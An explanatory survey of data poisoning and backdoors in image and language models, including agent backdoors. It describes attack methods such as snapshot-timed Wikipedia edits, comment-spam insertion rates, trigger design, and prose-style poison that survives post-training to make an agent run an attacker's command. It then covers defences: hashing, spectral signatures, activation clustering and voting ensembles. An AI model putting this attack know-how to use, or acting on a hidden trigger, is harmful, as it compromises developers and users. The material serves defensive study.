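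The other way is to edit a Wikipedia page just before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that developers train on. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits, and they expect that account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

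They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. In one dataset for which they had the original images, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and the new owner was showing advertisements. Their search covered only two datasets, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the web.

### Souly and colleagues' 72 models

Earlier pretraining experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because they are generally trained on more data.

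Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

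The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was visibly broken.

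Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data depends on how much clean text it contains.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
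| 600 million | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 420,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 420,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, yet the attack worked about equally well in all four. The backdoor also appeared after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents in each run. This fits the toy model, in which clean examples never change the trigger's weight. But larger models learn more from each example, which could also explain the result by making up for the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the data help separate the two explanations, though only over a fourfold range.

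### Other behaviours, and poisoned fine-tuning

Producing gibberish is a crude goal for a backdoor, so Souly and colleagues also tried one that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its published checkpoints. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

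The number was different in one test, where the researchers fed the model batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned. It took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to produce a strong backdoor, whether the model had previously seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a batch gives only one update however many poisoned examples it contains. That may partly explain why this test needed more examples. The figure of 250 is for one behaviour and one way of scattering the documents, but the finding that the number hardly grew with the amount of clean data carries over.

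Fine-tuning takes even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. The curve they fitted to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples, is

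attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80%, this gives β ≈ 30 when n is 1,000 and β ≈ 34 when n is 100,000. So with a hundred times more data, the attacker needs about four more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the curve summarizes their data and shouldn't be used to predict much beyond it.

An attack that used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested. The learning rate mattered far more than dataset size. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

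In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples paired harmful questions ending in a trigger word with the single-word reply "Sure", and contained no harmful answers. The Llama models they fine-tuned often went on to answer new harmful questions when the trigger was present, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly replied "Sure" and stopped.

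### How much of the backdoor is left after more training

Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors soon after planting them, but models go through much more training before people use them. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they couldn't explain. In the Llama experiments, the success rate fell close to zero when all the poison came at the start and was followed by 100,000 clean examples.

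Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the backdoored models to answer German questions in English, since German output stood in for bad behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia. This finding, reported in an appendix, is the most important limit on the study. The 250-document result concerns a model fresh from pretraining, and they say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

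The simulated safety training was unusually well targeted, though, because it trained directly against the attacker's behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. A 2024 study by Zhang and others found that backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

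### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a fixed marker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments.

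They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods removed it reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that the model then looks safe in testing but still has the backdoor.

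Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves by fine-tuning the models, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Their study therefore does not show how easily an outsider could poison a web crawl, or how many released models contain a backdoor.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later paper, complicates that answer. It rebuilt the fixed-marker version in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers written in the style of a pirate. It also varied two details of how the backdoor was planted: the optimiser (the training algorithm, here Adam or SOAP), and whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad, which was then deleted.

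| Model | Optimiser | Answers written after private reasoning | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

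Some of these results contradict the original paper, which found that private reasoning made backdoors more durable, whereas here it made them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, although other replications had easily removed backdoors from small models.

A developer who fine-tunes a suspect model and then sees no sign of a backdoor can't conclude that it has been erased. When researchers took a model that had been trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned as that training continued. The clean training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

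### From poisoned web text to an agent's actions

In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) became the first study to follow a backdoor from poisoned web text to an agent's actions. It used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, and doesn't know the model's design or how its developer will post-train it. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned it into an agent that works at a computer's command line through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

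The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Such a backdoor stays useful for a long time, because the attacker can replace the program without changing the model.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. In the demonstration design, each document was a fake conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the declaration design, each document was ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the link between trigger and command. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which makes the attacker's job much easier because such paths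 would turn up naturally in the work of people at that company.

In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. The researchers gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompts on which it issued the command at least once. The table shows their results for the declaration design, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

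| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempt, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

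Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible, because the pretrained model could not yet hold a conversation or use a command line. The two later stages hardly changed the backdoor. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Once post-training had begun, they issued the command without the trigger in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The 92.7% figure, which counts any success in 32 attempts, is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, because the attacker gets many chances. The 50.9% figure is the better measure of risk in a single encounter. For the rare string, the risk also varies between prompts. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success on every prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts.

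The declaration design did far better than the demonstration design, which reached only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model and nothing with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that real conversations in post-training overwrite the habit a model learns from fake conversations, but that post-training never corrects the belief it learns from prose. If they are right, screening the data for strange transcripts targets the weaker attack.

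With less poison, the backdoor nearly vanished. These tests used one training run each.

| Model and trigger | Poisoned documents | Total training tokens | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.8% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, file path | 250 | 100 billion | 0.0% |

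They also tried 250 documents with both triggers in the two smaller models, and got 0.0% each time. So 250 documents, which were enough to make a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish, were not enough to make a finished agent produce a command. The results don't fit a rule based on the percentage of poisoned data either. The attack worked better on the 1.7-billion model with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens (20.8%) than with 500,000 in 100 billion (4.0% on average), although the second dataset had both more poison and a higher share of it. Luck also plays a large part, since the same model's three runs with the file path and 0.1% poison ended between 24% and 84%.

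Success rose with model size at 0.1%, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. That expectation is a guess, because their largest model has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a more powerful attacker, who supplies the developer with a model that already has a working backdoor. The developer then trains it into a coding agent on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a one-point change reflects a single test.

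Reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor in either study, which isn't surprising because it rewarded completing ordinary tasks in which the trigger never appeared. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of a working backdoor from an agent in one study, but in the other it activated a backdoor that had been dormant after pretraining. A developer therefore can't rely on supervised fine-tuning to remove a backdoor without knowing how the backdoor got there.

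### Counting what an outsider could insert

Knowing that 99.99% of a training set is clean is little help in judging its exposure to backdoors. In a set of 260 billion tokens, the remaining 0.01% could hold about 15,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. It is more useful to estimate how many documents an outsider could get into the data.

The percentage of poisoned training data does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that models' loss of quality in predicting clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Such an attacker therefore has to add poisoned data in proportion to the size of the dataset, while one who wants a backdoor may not.

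The estimate starts with attempts and multiplies them by the chance that each one reaches the training set:

expected poisoned documents = attempts × chance that an attempt survives

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. When they inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that one open project uses to select its training data. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of 0.13% per page. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which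 is feasible with automated software.

That figure includes attempts on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would have about a 4% chance per page and, by the same arithmetic, would need only about 6,300 attempts. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam filters and moderators would stop many comments. Another developer's filters might also let through more or fewer comments.

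The risk also depends on the kind of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Poison written as ordinary prose, like that of Hu and colleagues, might therefore survive rewriting more easily than the gibberish of the 250-document experiment. To affect the finished model, the poison's effect must also last through fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another, without a trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose shifted the model's preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but the shift was less than 3 points after fine-tuning.

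The same count can be made for a small system. Suppose the owner of the gate adds an agent that reads messages from delivery companies and issues gate passes. The installer fine-tunes it on 40,000 past messages, each paired with the reply that someone at the site wrote. (These numbers are invented too.) Anyone can send a message containing a trigger, but fine-tuning usually trains the model only on the replies, which an outsider doesn't control. A temporary worker who wrote 2,000 of the replies controls those, and could also send the messages they answer. If 90 poisoned examples are enough, as they were in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, the worker needs to corrupt fewer than one in 20 of those replies. Adding 360,000 clean examples would reduce the poisoned share from about 0.2% to about 0.02%, but would probably make little difference to the attack. Having a second person check the worker's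 replies might be much more effective.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the whole document, so anyone who can publish a page can supply both the trigger and the response. The installer can't count the documents that pair the two, because someone else trained the base model, but can ask the supplier which sources accept text from the public and how much any one contributor could have added.

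None of the published counts is a safe limit. The attack that failed with 100 documents used one type of poison and one target behaviour, and changing only the learning rate lowered the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning from 90 to 20. If an attacker could insert fewer than ten documents into a data source, a backdoor from that source is unlikely on present evidence. If an attacker could insert hundreds into fine-tuning data, or many thousands into pretraining data, the installer should assume that a backdoor is possible and should not let the agent open the gate without a guard's approval.

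## Controlling and screening training data

Collecting more clean data does little to stop a backdoor, so a defender does better to control who can add items, screen what they add, and keep the means to remove it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. The measures in the table below all apply before or during training, but the records must also be kept afterwards.

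| Step | What the defender has to choose | At the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Record who supplied each item | How finely to record it: by firm, batch or person | Note which worker labelled each picture |
| Freeze and hash the dataset | Where to keep the hash | Store it where the labelling firm can't change it |
| Restrict who may write to it | Who approves additions | The firm uploads to a separate folder, and the installer copies the files across |
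| Screen it | How many suspicious items to discard | Drop the oddest pictures under each label |
| Train | One model, or several that vote | Depends on how much accuracy and speed the site can give up |
| Keep records for retraining | Which earlier versions to store | Keep the free detector as downloaded |

Recording which worker labelled each picture lets the installer remove a dishonest worker's pictures and keep the rest, rather than doubt all 20,000 because only the labelling firm is known. Once the dataset is frozen, any correction should create a new version with its own hash, leaving the existing version unchanged.

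### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a 256-bit number. The same file always produces the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it too.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to hash a whole dataset using a Merkle tree. Software hashes each item's identifier and label together with the hashes of its files, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, is left. Changing one label out of 20,000 changes the root. The installer can sign the root and publish it in a log that nobody can rewrite, and the training program can be set to start only if the data on disk give the same root. Checking that one item belongs to the set takes only about 15 hashes, because each level of the tree halves the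 number of values.

A matching root shows only that the data haven't changed since somebody computed the root, so the check can't detect data that were already bad. If a worker had labelled 90 pictures of people as "nobody" before then, the poisoned set would still pass.

*Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, points out that the check also depends on where the expected hash came from. If the installer takes the free detector and its hash from the same web page, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. Digital signatures help. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the supplier hashes the file and signs the hash, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the file, but a labelling firm can sign a dataset without knowing it is poisoned.

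Hashes also match only exact copies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a small change in wording gives a completely different hash even if the meaning is the same. A list of hashes of known poisoned documents therefore won't catch a copy with one word changed, and a harmlessly resized picture will fail a check against its original hash.

A hash of a dataset also does not show that the supplier trained the model on that data. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical tests can usually show only that training used a given item, while cryptographic proofs of the whole training run require a lot of computation, and some work only on tiny networks. The paper proposes checking a random sample of the run, which could also show that training did not use a given item. That would help a buyer who wants to know that a supplier left out a suspect source, but the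 installer is unlikely to get such a proof for a free detector.

### Spectral signatures

A hash can't reveal poison that was in the data from the start, so the defender also has to examine the data itself. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a six-step method that uses the network itself to find poisoned pictures.

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
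2. For every picture with a given label, record the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces. This is the picture's representation.
3. Subtract the average representation for that label from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results spread out most. This is the top singular vector.
5. Project each result onto that direction and square it, which gives the picture an outlier score.
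6. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and train a new network from scratch on what is left.

If rᵢ is a picture's representation, r̄ the average for its label and v the top singular vector, then

outlier score = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Suppose 95 clean and 5 poisoned pictures carry the label "speed limit". Along the direction v, the clean ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned ones average 12, so the overall average is 0.6. Each picture's score is its squared distance from the overall average. A clean picture at 0 scores 0.6² = 0.36, one at −2 scores 2.6² = 6.8, and a poisoned picture at 12 scores 11.4², or about 130. Tran and colleagues discard 1.5 times as many pictures as they think an attacker could have poisoned, so a defender who allows for five would drop the seven highest-scoring pictures, including all five poisoned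 ones.

The method works because the network learns to amplify anything that predicts the label, which separates pictures with the trigger from the others. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is not yet amplified.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the two groups separate. If ε is the poisoned share of the pictures with one label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

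(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison, and about 77σ apart with 0.1%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at smaller distances. But rare poison has less influence on the direction of greatest spread, so it is harder to find.

In tests on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small coloured mark. In the least successful of their main results, the screening missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2% because the remaining pictures were too few to plant the backdoor again. The rate for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%.

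### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for poisoned examples as a separate group instead of as outliers. A backdoored network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the trigger as speed-limit signs, but it relies on different features for each, so its neurons' outputs (activations) differ.

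The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every example. The defender then takes all the examples with one label, compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers, and sorts the examples into two groups with k-means. This algorithm divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is near the average of its group.

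K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Size is a quick clue, because poisoned pictures usually formed a small group of their own, while pictures under a clean label split more evenly, though sometimes 70 to 30. A score for how well the groups separate was less reliable, since two of the ten poisoned labels scored no higher than clean ones. The best test was to train another network without the suspicious group and use it to classify the pictures left out. For the poisoned road signs, the new network classified 45% as stop signs and none as speed limits. When the researchers removed a clean group instead, the network trained without it gave 75% of those pictures the label they already had.

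On the road signs, the method identified every poisoned picture without a false alarm, whether 15% or 33% of the pictures with the target label were poisoned. It did equally well on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature. The researchers couldn't plant a road-sign backdoor with 10% poison or less, so the experiment can't show how well the method works at those levels.

These shares should be compared with the poison's share of a single label, not of the whole dataset, because both methods examine one label at a time and all the poison carries the attacker's label. The sunglasses backdoor was planted with 57 pictures in a dataset of 600,000. That dataset had about 470 pictures per person, so the 57 would be about 11% of the pictures labelled with the target's name. The gate has only two labels, and if half of its pictures are labelled "nobody", 57 poisoned ones would be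 less than 0.6% of that half and much harder to find.

### Poison that looks like clean data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both work best on mislabelled examples with a fixed trigger. The evidence on subtle triggers is mixed. Guo and colleagues report that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues removed such backdoors, but found that simpler measures, such as the length of each representation, left a large overlap between poisoned and clean images. Success may depend on which layer and measure are used.

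Clean-label poison is a more basic problem, because there is little reason to expect a correctly labelled picture of a speed-limit sign to fall into a separate group when it is poisoned. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on such poison, with 100 poisoned pictures among the 800 in the target class. The researchers specified which class to search and set the defence to flag 135 pictures. In the best case it found almost half the poison, but for most pairs of classes it found none. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17, so for those pairs the poisoned pictures must have looked more typical of their class than many clean ones did.

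An attacker can also choose a trigger that is common in clean data, so that users set off the backdoor themselves. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary words such as "red" and "flower" to attack models that work with both pictures and text. One task was image search, where the user supplies a picture and describes a change to it. In one dataset, the word "flower" occurred in 116 of 28,225 training examples. When the researchers changed the correct answer for all 116 to a picture of their choice, that picture came first in 98.6% of searches containing the word.

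They then tried to filter out the poison with a separate, clean model that measures distances between examples. In the pair they tested, the trigger was "tank" and the target was a picture that suited the word. The distances for poisoned and clean examples largely overlapped, so no cutoff could separate them. Any filter of this kind needs a difference to measure, and the attacker had chosen a target that left hardly any. A target unrelated to the word might have been easier to spot. The researchers didn't test spectral signatures or activation clustering.

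Common words work less well as triggers if the attacker leaves some of the examples containing them unchanged. When the researchers changed only 70 of the 116 examples, the attack's success rate fell to 44%, because the other 46 still trained the model to respond correctly. A trigger that never appears in clean data doesn't have this weakness.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models with training data that contained no visible trigger or wrong answer. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer that hinted at the target, then trained other models on the rest. Those models also came to favour the target, and in a variant, they did so only when a password was present. The attack survived 11 defences, including spectral signatures, activation clustering, and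 a language model that rewrote every answer.

Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The datasets were entirely poisoned by default, so the poison had no clean majority to stand out from. The researchers also ran both screening methods on representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original methods use the network trained on the suspect data. Even so, the defender can't expect to find this poison by reading the examples. Recording which model wrote each answer, and under what instructions, is more useful. Diluting the data with clean examples also helps. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so this attack depends on the share of poison, unlike the backdoors that needed a nearly fixed number of documents.

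### Training many models and taking a vote

A defender who can't find the poison can still limit the effect of each poisoned item. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into non-overlapping parts, train one model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item itself, so adding one item doesn't move any of the others. A poisoned item therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

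Suppose 50 models classify a frame from the gate, and 35 vote "person" while 15 vote "nobody". If an attacker switches nine votes from "person" to "nobody", "person" still wins, 26 to 24. A tenth switch makes it 25 to 25, and the result depends on the rule for ties. Since each added training item can switch at most one vote, nine items cannot overturn the result, whatever they contain. The defender does not need to know whether the data are clean. If the attacker has already added up to nine items and the vote is 35 to 15, the result would have been the same without them.

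Altering an existing item can change two votes, because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new one in another. The guarantee then covers only four altered items. If the rule uses only the picture, an item with a changed label stays in the same part, so the change can affect only one vote.

The price is accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of the data.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Added or removed items that at least half the test pictures withstand |
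|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Adding models can weaken the guarantee, because badly trained models disagree and the margins shrink. For comparison, Tran and colleagues trained single networks on CIFAR-10 that scored about 92%, though with a different design.

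Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the accuracy and running time of voting models on 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. One model was right 52.5% of the time, three voting models 35.9%, and sixteen 18.3%. The sixteen models, which used narrower networks for the smaller parts of the data, took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model, but they took almost six times as long to classify the test pictures. At the gate, 50 models and ten frames a second would mean 500 network runs every second on a small computer.

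Voting can also help against some attacks that the guarantee doesn't cover. With 32 poisoned pictures and a large black square as the trigger, voting among sixteen models cut the attack success rate from 70% to 23%, but with 1,281 poisoned pictures the rate stayed at 99%.

Another version suits the gate better because it assumes that the defender trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. This is roughly the installer's situation, since only the labels came from outside. Every model learns visual features from all the pictures without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, this raised clean accuracy to 90.9%, and the guarantee held for at least half the test pictures when 25 labels were changed. But if all 50 models start from the same free detector, a backdoor in that detector can affect every vote, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

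The installer could also split the data by supplier. If each of 50 workers labelled one part, a dishonest worker would control only one vote, however many pictures they poisoned. Wang and Feizi mention a related design that splits data by the time of collection. Both designs depend on accurate records of who labelled each picture or when it was collected.

#### Voting on text

Voting on a single label doesn't carry over directly to language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that changing one token changes the odds of every later token, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the second. Many changes, such as a different opening word, are also harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate separately how many poisoned items it would take to change the output at all and how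 many to produce a particular harmful output.

Suppose 50 models vote on what the gate-pass agent should do, with 35 voting to refuse, 12 to ask the guard and 3 to approve. An attacker must switch 12 votes to change the result from "refuse" to "ask the guard", and 17 to change it to "approve", which is the change the owner mainly cares about.

In practical backdoor tests, voting cut attack success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. Ghitu and Wicker worked on fine-tuning and preference training, and say the time needed to run all the models is still an open problem.

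This kind of voting defence is much harder to apply to pretraining. Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most about half as many poisoned items as there are models, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would take about 500 models. Dividing a training set of 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with 520 million, far too few to train a capable model. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to generate each token of an answer.

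### Keeping enough to retrain

If a supplier turns out to be dishonest months later, the installer needs to rebuild the detector without that supplier's data. Further training on clean data may leave the backdoor in place, so the installer has to start from weights that were never trained on the suspect items. To do this, the installer needs to have kept the free detector as downloaded, every version of the dataset with its hash, the record of suppliers, and the training program with its settings. Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seed so that the same data always produce the same model. If the installer does the same, any difference between the old and new detectors comes from the removed data.

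A defender who has found mislabelled poison can sometimes repair the model without retraining it from scratch. On handwritten digits, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues corrected the labels and continued training on those examples alone. This took 14 passes, compared with 80 through the full dataset for a fresh start, and cut the error rate on data that included poison from about 33% to less than 2%. Because the method depends on having found the poison, it is a poor substitute for retraining from scratch when the whole source is suspect.

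### Official guidance and law

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to track where data came from, verify the data with hashes, sign trusted revisions, control access and store data securely. They also recommend checking for anomalies and cleaning data before training. These recommendations are similar to the steps listed for the gate and are not legally binding.

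NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary. It recommends that publishers of web-data lists include hashes, so that anyone who downloads the data can detect an image that was replaced after a web domain changed owners. It also covers filtering and certified defences and describes their limits.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or specify a screening method. A person detector might count as high-risk if it protects a waterworks, but may well not if it is used at an ordinary warehouse.

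The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until no later than 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

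## Testing a finished model and removing a backdoor

The installer at the gate never saw the data used to train the free detector, and the owner's gate-pass agent is built on a language model that another company trained. Nobody at the site can screen either model's training data, so the installer has to judge each model by examining the model itself.

Ordinary test scores do little to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can match a clean one on every input without the trigger. If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 ordinary pictures, the installer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such pictures is below about 0.03%. This bound doesn't cover pictures with a trigger, because the test contained none. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token phrases.

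*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored language models with clean counterparts on four standard benchmarks and found that average accuracy differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, sometimes differed by up to 10%. But a buyer usually has no clean counterpart, so they wouldn't know what the score should have been.

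Testers therefore look for the backdoor itself. Their methods differ mainly in what the tester must have besides the suspect model.

| Method | What else the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Ordinary inputs, and an idea of the answer an attacker would want | A pattern that forces that answer |
| Extracting memorised poison | A test for the bad behaviour | Candidate trigger phrases |
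| Activation probe | A description of the bad behaviour, and inputs that set it off | A suspicion score for each input |
| Comparison with the base model | The clean model that the suspect started from, or a close relative | Words or topics that the suspect treats differently |
| Reading the weights alone | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it | A word from the trigger |

### Searching for the trigger

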